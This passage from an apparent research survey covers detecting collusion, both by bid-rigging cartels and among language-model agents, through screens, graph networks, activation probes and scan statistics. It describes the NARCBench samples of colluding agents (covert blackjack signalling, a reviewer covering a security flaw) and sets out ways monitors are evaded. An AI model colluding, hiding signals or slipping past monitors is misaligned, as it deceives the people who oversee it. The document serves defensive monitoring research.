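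The scores also varied a lot between norms. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the human majority in every case about the occupied bathroom but in only 62.5% of cases about the refrigerator. All three models were more accurate on prohibitions than on obligations, averaging 82% against 68%. He and colleagues suggest that the training texts may contain more prohibitions. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions, which had to state who was married to whom, that nobody else was in the house, and that an event missing from the story had not happened.

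### What newer work has found

The pilot study gave the models the norms. Inferring unfamiliar norms from a group's behaviour is harder, and recent models still have trouble with it. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can learn the norms of a new community by interacting with it. The agents learned from their own violations but not from other agents' violations or compliance. Training them to predict which actions are permissible, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat.

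This is a serious weakness for a monitor, which commits no violations of its own and so can learn only from watching other agents.

Language models can also make mistakes when reasoning about norms they are given. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared their reasoning with findings from psychology and found human-like biases. One is the content effect, where a model's acceptance of an argument depends partly on its subject matter, when only its logical form should count. A model judging violations with this bias might treat two violations of the same rule differently because one involves a more familiar situation.

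*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a language model as a judge inside a working group of agents. The agents report each other, and reports can lead to bans. The judge receives the list of norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason. It returns 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation, with an explanation of one to three sentences. It is instructed not to make assumptions about the broader context or unstated norms.

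These instructions probably reduce far-fetched accusations, but they also make this judge badly suited to finding collusion. Because it examines one agent's actions at a time, it would miss the three pricing programs from the previous section, whose individual prices look random. It also depends on somebody filing a report, and the colluders have no reason to report each other.

### How much of the field uses deep learning

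In their systematic review, Alcaraz and colleagues searched for studies published between 2009 and 2024, collected 80 papers and kept 35. They sorted the methods into groups such as frequency thresholds, log analysis, reasoning, data mining and language processing. The data-mining group includes all kinds of machine learning, so the review gives only a rough idea of what share of the studies trained deep networks.

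Deep learning still seems to have been uncommon. Only two of the 35 studies used large language models, both to classify rules in legal texts. The review proposes combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning in a second phase of research, after shared test environments and standard measures. None of the studies used audio or video. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares five models with human judges on stories told in pictures, and reports no earlier work on whether such models can reason about norms.

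Among other gaps, the review excludes preprints and does not cite Vinitsky and colleagues, so we can't tell from it how much deep-learning work exists. It also shows that the older methods have had limited testing. Six of the 35 studies had no experiments, and another 13 used only toy examples.

Some current work deliberately keeps the judgement of norms out of the neural network. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a system that combines an agent that learns by trial and error with advisors representing interested parties, such as the user and the manufacturer. The advisors argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns from their verdicts. Alcaraz chose explicit arguments for this step because learning only by trial and error does not guarantee what a system has learned.

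A person must supply the norms in advance, but a separate algorithm learns the exceptions from records of behaviour. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft unless the manager does it. The algorithm presents these exceptions as a graph of arguments that a person can inspect.

An algorithm that learns exceptions from behaviour could learn to permit collusion if the records include undetected cases. Suppose a committee's rules forbid private calls to suppliers, but in the records members regularly call suppliers when a bid contains an arithmetic error. The algorithm might reasonably infer an exception for correcting errors. If two colluders also regularly call Birch before a vote, it might infer an exception for those calls too.

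Alcaraz also studies what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms. For example, an agent on the committee might insert an arithmetic error into a bid to create an excuse to call the supplier. A monitor that checked only whether the exception applied would not detect this.

Where the tests are clear, none of the systems discussed here had to detect collusion. Vinitsky and colleagues used tasks involving berries and pollution, and He and colleagues used household stories. Alcaraz used a simulated taxi, standard classification datasets and a set of small decision problems for norm avoidance. The review of 35 studies doesn't mention collusion.

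### Labels for violations that nobody noticed

A detector trained on punishments learns what the group punishes, so it can't learn from collusion that nobody has noticed. The scheme of Vinitsky and colleagues counts every missed chance to punish as approval, which is worse than missing data. In the earlier example, committee members rebuked 2 of 10 traded votes, and the classifier gave such votes a score of about 0.90. If they had noticed none of the ten, all ten would have entered the training data as approved behaviour, and the score would have fallen to 0. A designer could leave out the unpunished cases, but the classifier would then have no examples of acceptable behaviour.

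The example also shows that a group doesn't need to catch every violation. Rebuking two of the ten trades was enough because the classifier could recognise the other eight as the same kind of behaviour. In practice, though, the trades people notice are likely to be clumsy. A network trained on them may learn the signs of clumsiness and miss more careful colluders.

Learning a norm from demonstrations does not require punishments. In *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, Biancacci studies agents that share a limited resource under a norm of private areas. The method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Biancacci applies it to an expert that respects the private areas and to an agent that follows no norm. Where the two reward functions differ by more than a threshold, a classifier predicts that the norm is in force.

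Training teaches the network how norm-followers differ from everyone else, so someone must first identify the norm-followers. If two of the committees chosen as honest experts contain undetected vote traders, the network will also learn from their trades.

Human judges can label violations that the group ignored, but only if the record contains enough evidence. The judges in He and colleagues' study had a complete list of at most 30 events to read. If two agents arrange their votes in a private channel, a judge who reads only the public messages may label the meeting honest, and training on that label will make the network more likely to make the same mistake.

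An institution, such as a court or a compliance office, can also supply verdicts, but the network needs ones that the group recognises. *Normative Modules* (2024) tested language-model agents in a fruit-harvesting game with several institutions that each classified behaviour as acceptable or not. Agents with a module for learning norms were quicker to work out which institution the rest of the group followed. But a group of colluders may follow its own authority, and a detector that copied that authority's verdicts would classify the collusion as acceptable.

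Researchers can get labelled examples of collusion by creating it themselves. Mohsin and Rahman instructed some of their agents to collude, so they knew which episodes were collusive even when nothing in the public messages revealed it. However, a detector trained on these episodes learns what collusion looks like when agents are told to collude, and agents that start colluding on their own may behave differently. Records of real cartels don't have this limitation, but they include only the cartels that were caught.

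## Learned detectors against statistical screens in proven bid-rigging cartels

Competition authorities and courts have investigated many cartels that rigged bids for public contracts, and their decisions often establish who colluded and when. The bids remain in official records, so researchers can label each tender (a call for bids and the bids it received) as collusive or competitive and compare detectors on the same data. The agents here are firms, mostly road builders in Switzerland and construction companies in the Japanese region of Okinawa.

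The Swiss cartels met regularly to divide up contracts. They chose which member would win and then agreed on its price, so that the others could submit higher phantom, or "cover", bids. This tends to bunch the losing bids together and to widen the gap between the two lowest bids, because the chosen member has to win.

### Three screens on two tenders

A screen is a statistic that tends to take unusual values under collusion. Here, it is computed from the bids in one tender. Suppose a school district asks four firms to bid on repaving a car park. In one version the firms compete, and in the other they have agreed on the winner. The bids are invented and given in thousands of dollars.

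| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 104, 113, 123 | 120, 126, 127, 128 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Percentage difference | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Normalised distance | 0.52 | 2.25 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. It is 10.2/110 in the competitive tender and 3.6/125.25 in the rigged one.

The percentage difference is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the lowest bid. It barely changes in this example.

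The normalised distance divides the same gap by the average gap between neighbouring bids. The competitive bids are 4, 9 and 10 apart, an average of 7.67, so their normalised distance is 4/7.67, or about 0.52. The rigged bids are 6, 1 and 1 apart, which gives 6/2.67, or about 2.25. A high value means that the winning bid is far from the losing bids, which are close together.

Real cartels don't always differ this clearly from honest bidders. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) lists these statistics for 13 markets in seven countries. In the Swiss D market, the median coefficient of variation was 3.1% in rigged tenders and 8.3% in competitive ones, much like the car park. In Swiss A, the medians were 4.6% and 6.5%, and a quarter of the rigged tenders had values above 6.9%. The median percentage difference in Swiss A was smaller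 in rigged tenders than in competitive ones.

A fixed threshold also transfers poorly between markets. A rule that flags every tender with a coefficient of variation below 3% would catch a little under half of the rigged tenders in Swiss D and flag few of the competitive ones. In Okinawa C, a market for small contracts, the same rule would flag more than three quarters of the tenders labelled competitive.

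### Letting an algorithm combine the screens

Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, used an algorithm to set the weight of each screen. Their data covered 584 tenders from four Swiss cartels, about half of them rigged. The cartels were "complete", meaning that every bidder in the rigged tenders was a member. The 65 predictors were the screens, their squares and their products.

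The lasso, a regression that drops predictors that contribute little, had a recall of 86% at a false-alarm rate of 18%. An ensemble, a weighted average of several algorithms, had a recall of 83% at a false-alarm rate of 15%. Both methods classified 84% of the tenders correctly. With a stricter threshold, the number of missed cartels rose much faster than the number of false alarms fell.

The lasso relied most on the normalised distance and the coefficient of variation. Removing both hardly reduced its accuracy, because other screens carry much of the same information.

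These results come from random splits of the tenders, so the algorithm had usually been trained on other tenders rigged by the same cartel, which makes the task easier. Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Public procurement cartels*, combined many screens in a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its accuracy was 97% when they trained and tested it on a single cartel, but 70–84% across cartel types and countries.

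Honest bidders also weaken the signal. If a fifth firm, outside the cartel, bids 140 in the rigged car park tender, the coefficient of variation doubles to 5.7% and the normalised distance falls to 1.2, although the cartel's bids are the same. Cartels that face such outsiders are called "incomplete". Imhof and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 61–77% when researchers applied methods developed for complete cartels to incomplete ones.

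*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) addresses this problem by computing the screens for every subgroup of three or four bids. The five car park bids contain 15 such subgroups. The one with all four cartel members and no outsider restores the original values of 2.9% and 2.25. An investigator wouldn't know which subgroup that is, so the algorithm receives the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each screen over all the subgroups. This raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. The gain may be modest because honest tenders also contain some tightly bunched subgroups by chance, which is also a problem when testing every possible trio of pricing programs.

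### Turning bids into pictures

A convolutional network can look for patterns that nobody has turned into a screen. Huber and Imhof (2023), in *Flagging cartel participants with deep learning based on convolutional neural networks*, gave one pictures of how a firm bids against its rivals. They first rescale each tender so that the lowest bid becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled bid = (bid − lowest bid) / (highest bid − lowest bid)

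After rescaling, the four rigged car park bids become 0, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Each picture shows one firm's bids over many tenders. It has one point for each rival in each tender, with the firm's rescaled bid on the horizontal axis and the rival's on the vertical axis. If the cartel chose the firm to win the car park tender, its three points from that tender lie on the left edge at heights 0.75, 0.875 and 1. If the firm submitted a cover bid, most of its points lie near the top right corner. Competitive bids usually scatter over the whole square, so empty areas can also be a sign of collusion.

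Huber and Imhof drew separate pictures for the periods during and after each cartel, a few hundred in total. The network classified about 95% of new pictures correctly when they trained and tested it on data from the same country. Accuracy was 85–86% when they trained it on Japanese data and tested it on Swiss data, and 84% when they did the reverse.

The two averages are similar, but the networks made opposite errors. The network trained in Japan recognised over 99% of the colluding Swiss firms, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms. The network trained in Switzerland cleared over 99% of the competing Japanese firms, so nearly all its mistakes were missed colluders. An authority in another country that used one of these networks wouldn't know which error to expect until it had labelled cases of its own.

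Huber and Imhof also checked how much of the accuracy came from the network itself by replacing it with simpler methods that used hand-defined features of the same pictures, such as the share of points in each quarter of the square. These methods did almost as well in the Swiss and Japanese data, where most of the improvement came from a human decision to plot firms against each other. But in Italian data, the convolutional network did much better, perhaps because the collusive patterns were less obvious.

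### Connecting the bids in a graph

*Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (Gomes, Kueck and colleagues, 2024) treats each bid as a node in a graph and connects related bids with edges. Depending on what the dataset records, an edge can connect two bids in the same tender, successive bids by one company, bids for work in the same place, or bids by companies from the same place. The network repeatedly updates the numbers at each node by mixing in those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. After three rounds, a bid's score can depend on bids up to three edges away.

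Gomes and colleagues compared this graph network with an ordinary neural network that received the same inputs, including seven screens, but no connections. They trained a separate pair of networks on each of six datasets, and the graph network had the higher balanced accuracy on all six. For Japan, the reported figures imply that the graph network had a recall of 88% at a false-alarm rate of about 6%, compared with 79% at about 19% for the ordinary network.

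The test may have been somewhat easy for both networks. Gomes and colleagues kept each company's bids together when they split the data into training and test sets, but two companies in the same tender could still end up in different sets. All bids in a tender share the same screen values, so some of the test values may also have appeared in the training data.

Performance was much worse in new countries. The graph network trained in Japan had a recall of 64% at a false-alarm rate of about 8% in the Swiss canton of Ticino, but it flagged almost nothing in Brazil. In Italy its balanced accuracy was 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

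### Weighting the neighbours

Imhof and colleagues designed their graph attention network for this problem of transfer. Each node is a whole tender, described by nine screens, and edges connect tenders with mostly the same bidders. "Attention" here means that some neighbours count more than others. The score of a neighbour depends on how many bidders the two tenders share and how close in time they are:

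score = (bidders in both tenders / bidders in either tender) × e^(−(time apart)²/λ)

The parameter λ sets how quickly the influence of older and newer tenders fades. The network then converts the scores of a tender's neighbours, which include the tender itself, into weights that add up to 1. It divides e^score for each neighbour by the sum of e^score over all the neighbours.

Suppose firms P, Q, R and S bid for the car park. A year earlier, P, Q, R and T bid for a cycle path, and two years before that, P, Q, R and S bid for a bridge approach. With λ set to 4 and time in years, the weights for the car park are:

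| Tender | Shared bidders | Time factor | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park itself | 4/4 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.1% |
| Cycle path | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 29.4% |
| Bridge approach | 4/4 = 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 20.5% |

If the coefficients of variation are 7%, 3% and 2%, the weighted average is 4.8%. The car park tender looked competitive on its own, but averaging it with its neighbours makes it look more suspicious. This can help detect a cartel whose bids occasionally look normal. The real network averages 64 learned combinations of the nine screens instead of the screens themselves, and it does this twice before producing a classification.

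The formula weights neighbours by shared bidders and closeness in time, two factors chosen by hand. Training determines only λ, which sets how fast the effect of time fades, and how to combine the screens. In a standard graph attention network, training would also determine which neighbours matter.

The formula's scores lie between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. A tender with 50 neighbours therefore gives its own screens a weight of at most about 5%. This could matter in small markets, where the same firms bid in nearly every tender.

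### Results in markets the network had not seen

To test transfer, Imhof and colleagues trained the network on all markets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each market. They compared the network with an ensemble that uses each tender's screens in isolation, like the one in Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*.

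| Detector | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Screens with machine learning (Huber and Imhof, 2019) | Complete cartels, same markets | 84% |
| Earlier screen methods, as Imhof and colleagues report | Incomplete cartels | 61–77% |
| Convolutional network (Huber and Imhof, 2023) | Same country | 95% |
| Convolutional network (Huber and Imhof, 2023) | Other country | 84–86% |
| Ensemble (Imhof and colleagues) | Unseen market, eight markets | 76% |
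| Graph attention network (Imhof and colleagues) | Unseen market, eight markets | 91% |
| Ensemble (Imhof and colleagues) | Unseen market, eleven markets | 74% |
| Graph attention network (Imhof and colleagues) | Unseen market, eleven markets | 84% |

The rows are not all comparable, because the convolutional network classifies firms and the other detectors classify tenders. The last four rows do allow a direct comparison. (The abstract speaks of twelve markets in the larger test, but the detailed results cover eleven.)

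In the combined published counts for the eight markets, the graph attention network had a recall of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, compared with 75% and 35% for the ensemble. In the larger test, which added Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the network had a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, compared with 71% and 27% for the ensemble.

The network performed worse than the ensemble in Swiss D, where a few firms bid for nearly every tender. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 38 competitive tenders, compared with 13 for the ensemble, and missed more of the rigged ones. Imhof and colleagues suspect that too much information from neighbouring rigged tenders carried over to competitive tenders held soon after the cartel ended.

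### How large the advantage really is

The 91% is probably too optimistic a forecast for a new market. Imhof and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings and reported the combination with the best average accuracy on the test markets themselves. In their first search, over 15 learning rates, accuracy ranged from 79% to 89%, with a median of 86%. An authority with no labelled cases in its own market couldn't choose the best setting this way.

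Small changes in the network's size also had large and irregular effects. Accuracy was 91% with 64 hidden channels (learned combinations), but 82% with 48 and 84% with 80, which suggests that the 91% was partly luck. The ensemble, meanwhile, ran with its software's default settings. Still, even the worst of the 15 learning rates beat the ensemble's 76%, so the network's lead seems real, but smaller than 15 points.

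The labelling may also help the network. In Switzerland and Okinawa, the labels mostly follow the calendar, with collusive tenders before an investigation and competitive ones after it. Tenders close together in time therefore usually have the same label, and averaging over them should improve accuracy. Averaging would help less against firms that rig one contract and compete for the next. The Swedish cases were closer to this second pattern, since the courts found separate agreements limited to certain regions or periods. There the network had a recall of 71% at a false-alarm rate of 28%, though Sweden also differs from the other markets in other respects.

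None of these studies compares pure deep learning with hand-written rules. The best network receives nine screens that economists designed, connected by a formula that its developers chose. Its success is evidence for combining learned detectors with expert knowledge, but little evidence that a network could discover collusion from raw bids alone.

### The milk cartel

All the markets in the table involve construction. Imhof and colleagues also tested their network on a cartel that supplied milk to schools in Ohio. The network flagged a smaller share of the collusive tenders (44 of 200, or 22%) than of the competitive ones (186 of 692, or 27%). Its AUROC was 0.485, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 78% a program would have reached by never flagging anything.

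The screens differed little between collusive and competitive tenders. The median coefficient of variation was 5.0% in collusive tenders and 4.5% in competitive ones, and the median normalised distance was 0.80 in both. More than three quarters of the tenders had only three bids, too few to show much of a pattern. Some cartel members also stayed out of tenders to protect a firm that had traditionally supplied the school district, and the screens can't capture this because they are calculated only from submitted bids. The test also excluded tenders with one or two bids because the screens need at least three.

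The graph network of Gomes and colleagues also performed poorly, although it was trained and tested within the Ohio milk market. Its recall averaged only 37% at a false-alarm rate of about 15%, and the results varied widely between runs.

Imhof and colleagues left Ohio out of their training data because the screens did not separate its collusive tenders from the rest, which they could see only because they had the labels. Without labels, an authority that screens an unfamiliar market can't tell whether a lack of flags means honest competition or a cartel like the one in Ohio. In California, the network flagged 78 of 1,245 road tenders, and Imhof and colleagues take this as support for the view that the market was competitive. An earlier statistical test also supports this view, but the low number of flags alone would be weak evidence.

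### Learning only from cartels that authorities caught

Harrington and Imhof explain that supervised learning needs data with episodes of both collusion and competition. The collusive episodes come from cartels that authorities caught, which may be easier to detect than the rest. The Ticino cartel had a written convention on how to allocate contracts, and some Swiss cartels met every week. Large, organised cartels may leave clearer patterns in the bids as well as more witnesses and documents. If so, accuracy on these cartels overstates how well a detector would find the others, but nobody can measure by how much without a sample of undiscovered cartels.

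The competitive examples are also unusual because most come from the same markets shortly after a cartel collapsed, when firms may bid especially aggressively or may still be colluding. In Okinawa C, the attention network flagged 36 of the 143 supposedly competitive tenders. Imhof and colleagues point to earlier signs that bid rigging continued there, so some of these flags may have been correct.

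Some of the collusive labels are uncertain too. The Japanese authority established collusion only in Okinawa A+, the market for the largest contracts. In the three other Okinawa markets, the collusive labels are based on when the tenders took place and on indirect evidence. That evidence includes the study by Huber, Imhof and Ishii, in which a screen-based model classified most of the earlier tenders as collusive. Using one screen-based model to support the labels for testing another is somewhat circular. These three markets supply 496 of the 1,744 tenders labelled collusive in the eight-market test.

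Cartels can also learn to avoid detection. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) finds that the Ticino cartel aligned its bids with indicators of the firms' costs, which hid the usual statistical signs of collusion. Huber and Imhof mention an earlier study in which tests like Bajari and Ye's missed pairs of firms that had colluded in Ticino. Gomes and colleagues' graph network, trained on part of the Ticino data, still recognised 97% of the cartel's remaining bids, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

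A cartel that knew about the screens could evade them by raising every bid by the same percentage. Suppose the four car park firms work out their competitive bids and each add 20%. The bids of 100, 104, 113 and 123 become 120, 124.8, 135.6 and 147.6. The district pays $20,000 more, but the coefficient of variation is still 9.3%, the percentage difference 4.0% and the normalised distance 0.52. All nine screens in the attention network stay the same because none of them depends on the overall price level, and the rescaled pictures for the convolutional network don't change either. To detect this cartel, an investigator would need evidence from outside the tender, such as the firms' costs or the price of similar work elsewhere.

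## Detecting collusion among language-model agents from their messages and activations

Cartel investigators mostly work from bids because they didn't witness the firms making their deal. Someone who operates a group of language-model agents usually has much more evidence, including a log of the agents' messages and tool calls. An operator who runs the models on its own computers can also record their activations, the numbers each network computes internally while an agent writes.

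### Reading the transcript

The simplest monitor is another language model that reads the transcript and flags anything that looks suspicious. The judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* examined one accused agent at a time, but a transcript judge can compare all the messages from agents 2 and 4 of the laptop committee over four rounds. Its instructions can also include a description of the threat or a few labelled examples.

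A text classifier trained on labelled transcripts might learn, for example, that colluders tend to raise doubts about the leading bid early and then back each other up. But it can only use what the agents write in the channels it monitors, and colluders may write very little there. In 57% of the attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiments, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. The best monitor they could build from the agents' public positions had a recall of 5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In principle, agents can also hide a message in ordinary text so well that no reader could find it.

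Mohsin and Rahman also cite a 2026 study by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

### Interaction graphs and combined tests

Other monitors focus more on which agent does what. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes one that first builds a graph of the system from its specifications, such as the agents' roles, tasks and tools. While the agents work, the monitor looks for behaviour that doesn't fit their capabilities and permissions, and for sequences of steps that match a library of attack paths. It adds new attack patterns to the library as it discovers them.

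On the laptop committee, the graph might permit only agent 1 to send emails. An email from agent 4 to Birch would then stand out even if its wording were innocent. But if agents 2 and 4 trade votes in the shared channel, they use only connections that the graph permits.

Some detectors are neural networks trained on the graph of messages, much as Gomes and colleagues did with bids. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, with its own detector, which uses activations. G-Safeguard learns from labelled graphs of attacks, while BlindGuard learns to recognise anomalies without such labels. Both assume that the agents work in synchronised rounds. In many real systems, each agent starts as soon as its inputs are ready, so messages arrive at irregular times and the graph no longer resembles those in the training data.

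A single textual sign of collusion is usually weak, so *Audit the Whisper*, a 2025 paper by Om Tailor, combines several. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the method applies text-based tests to repeated runs with fixed groups of agents and accumulates the results. For example, if three independent tests each return a result that only 10% of honest groups would produce, only 1 honest group in 1,000 would produce all three.

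Tests on the same transcript are rarely independent. If agents 2 and 4 are copies of one model with the same writing habits, a test for shared phrases and a test for similar arguments may both detect those habits. Multiplying the two results would overstate the evidence.

### Training a probe on an agent's internal state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through dozens of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Rose and colleagues tested, has 64 layers and 5,120 activations per layer for every token.

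An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Rose and colleagues train theirs as follows:

1. Run committee discussions in which two of the four agents have a secret instruction to collude.
2. For each agent, save the activations at the end of each public message, from a layer near the middle of the network, and average them over three rounds.
3. Label each agent's list of numbers as "colluder" or "honest".
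4. Rescale each number so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training examples.
5. Use logistic regression to find a weight for every number, so that the weighted sum is high for colluders and low for honest agents. Then rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1.

The probe's score for a new agent is the weighted sum of its rescaled activations. If there were only three activations, with values 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0 and weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the score would be 0.6 × 1.0 + 0 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 2.0, or 2.2.

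This is deep learning only in a limited sense, because the deep network is the agent's own and the probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. By the middle layers, the agent's network has turned the text into numbers that represent much of its meaning, so the probe only has to find a useful combination of them. A weighted sum of raw words would probably do much worse, because the same words can appear in an honest argument or a dishonest one.

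Rose and colleagues replaced the logistic regression probe with a small neural network, which did worse on tasks outside the training data. The average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.56 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.89 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B, probably because there were few training examples. Only 36 collusive discussions passed their quality checks, which gives 144 agents, far fewer than the 5,120 weights. Even for logistic regression, they penalised large weights and stopped the fitting early, after eight steps, which slightly improved the results on new scenarios.

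With so few examples, a probe could easily pick up an irrelevant difference between colluding and honest agents. Rose and colleagues therefore gave some honest agents a forceful style, used the same names in the collusive and honest versions of each scenario, and varied the private channel from Slack messages to a conversation in a stairwell. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. These precautions rule out some accidental differences, but every colluder still had the instruction to collude in its context, so the probe may respond to the instruction instead of the decision to follow it.

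Probes also require access to the activations. A company can probe a model it hosts, and so can anyone who runs a model with freely available weights, but a customer who rents a closed model over the internet can't.

### From five scores to one verdict

Suppose a probe gives the five agents of the laptop committee scores of 0.2, 2.4, −0.3, 2.1 and 0.1, on a scale where honest agents' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The district needs one verdict on whether anyone is colluding.

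One option is to use only the highest score, 2.4, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. This works when at least one colluder has a clearly high score, but it ignores agent 4's score, which is also high.

The generalised likelihood ratio uses all the scores. It compares the best explanation that involves collusion with the best one that doesn't:

ratio = (highest likelihood of the scores if some subgroup colludes) / (highest likelihood if nobody does)

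"Highest" means the maximum across every candidate subgroup and every value of the unknown quantities, such as how far collusion raises a score. Rose and colleagues work this out for groups of four with two colluders, assuming that the scores are independent and normally distributed and that collusion raises both colluders' scores by the same amount. The test then simplifies to the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two. The researchers concede that real scores generally won't be independent.

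That version requires the monitor to know how many agents collude. A scan statistic avoids this by trying subgroups of every size, and Mohsin and Rahman adapt the idea to agents. Leaving the size free in the same likelihood ratio gives the following value for a subgroup of *k* agents out of *n*:

scan value = (sum of the subgroup's scores − *k* × mean of all scores) / √(*k*(1 − *k*/*n*))

The numerator measures how far the subgroup's total exceeds what *k* average committee members would have. The denominator puts subgroups of different sizes on a common scale, so that the value for any subgroup chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 1 if everyone is honest.

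The mean of the five scores is 4.5/5, or 0.9. The table shows the best subgroup of each size.

| Subgroup | Sum of scores | Minus *k* × 0.9 | Divided by | Scan value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.894 | 1.68 |
| Agents 2 and 4 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.095 | 2.46 |
| Agents 1, 2 and 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.095 | 1.83 |
| Agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.894 | 1.34 |

The pair has the highest value, 2.46, compared with 1.68 for agent 2 alone, so the scan also identifies the suspects. Adding agent 1 lowers the value because agent 1's score is below average.

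Five agents can form 30 subgroups, not counting the whole committee, but the scan only has to check these four because the highest-scoring agents always give the highest value for a subgroup of any given size. This makes it possible to scan large groups, but only if each agent's score carries some evidence of its own. The individual prices of the three pricing programs carried none, so a probe could only help there if the collusion left a trace in the programs' internal states.

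Searching through many pairs still raises the chance of a false alarm, as it did with the pricing programs. A pair named in advance would score above 2.46 in only about 0.7% of honest committees. But the committee contains ten pairs, so up to 7% of honest committees would have at least one pair that high, and the share grows when the scan includes groups of other sizes.

### Why no single test is best

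With exact knowledge of which agents might collude and how far their scores would rise, a monitor could use the best test, the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has higher recall at the same false-alarm rate. In practice, both are unknown. Rose and colleagues report that no known test is best for every group size and signal strength, and they think it likely that none exists.

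Two more made-up committees illustrate the problem. In the first, one agent shows a strong signal of collusion, with scores of 3.0, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 across the committee. In the second, three agents show a faint signal, with scores of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.0. The table gives the scan values from two tests, one that assumes a single colluder and one that assumes three. The last row shows the average for honest committees, which always look a little suspicious because the test picks the subgroup with the highest scores.

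| Committee | Test for one colluder | Test for three colluders |
|---|---|---|
| One strong signal | 2.68 | 1.28 |
| Three faint signals | 1.07 | 2.36 |
| Average honest committee | 1.30 | 1.51 |

Each test scores the other test's committee lower than the average honest committee. A scan over all sizes would find both high values, but it tries more subgroups, so it needs a higher threshold than a test designed for the right size and will miss some collusion that such a test would catch.

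The same trade-off applies across rounds. The monitor should use each agent's highest score if agents collude rarely but leave a strong signal, and the sum of each agent's scores if they collude constantly but leave a faint one.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers. In each tier, four agents work together, and two of them have instructions to collude. Those two first discuss the collusion in a private channel. Matching control runs contain only honest agents.

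The Core tier provides the training data. Its 50 committee scenarios come from 17 fields such as medicine, law and sport. In one, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients receives a liver. The evidence favours a teacher with a good prognosis, but the hospital's largest benefactor wants it to go to a retired executive. Two members have instructions to argue for the executive without mentioning the benefactor.

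The Transfer tier has six other kinds of task: code review, stock analysis, software deployment, a knowledge base, a research report and a news story. In the code-review task, one colluder submits a program with a security flaw and the other writes a thorough-looking review that raises only minor points of style. The honest reviewers almost always catch the flaw, but the run still counts as collusive because the detector is meant to find the attempt.

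The third tier, Stego, tests covert signalling in a game of blackjack. Each pair of colluders invents its own code before play begins. One colluder tracks the cards that have appeared and signals to its partner when the remaining cards are favourable, using what looks like ordinary table talk. The partner then bets more. Some pairs used their code badly. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42 over the 20 collusive games and was negative in three. Rose and colleagues kept those games because the colluders were still trying to collude.

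They trained a separate probe for each of four open-weight models and used it on the other tiers without retraining. They tried five ways to combine the agents' scores or activations. Three use only the probe's scores: the highest score, the top two scores minus the rest, and a small classifier on four features of the scores, such as their range. The fourth sorts the agents by score and trains a second classifier on their full activations. The fifth measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC on Transfer, then on Stego.

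| Method | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Top two minus the rest | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Four features of the scores | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted activations | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
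| Similarity of activations | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on covert signalling, although the probes were trained only on committees. This is impressive for Qwen and Llama, where all five methods did almost equally well. The GPT-OSS result depends on picking the right method after seeing the scores, whereas an operator has to choose one before knowing who colluded. On GPT-OSS, the similarity of activations scored 0.99, but the top-two test scored 0.40, which is worse than chance. Three of the six Transfer tasks also had no usable collusive runs from GPT-OSS, because the agents refused or the runs failed the audit.

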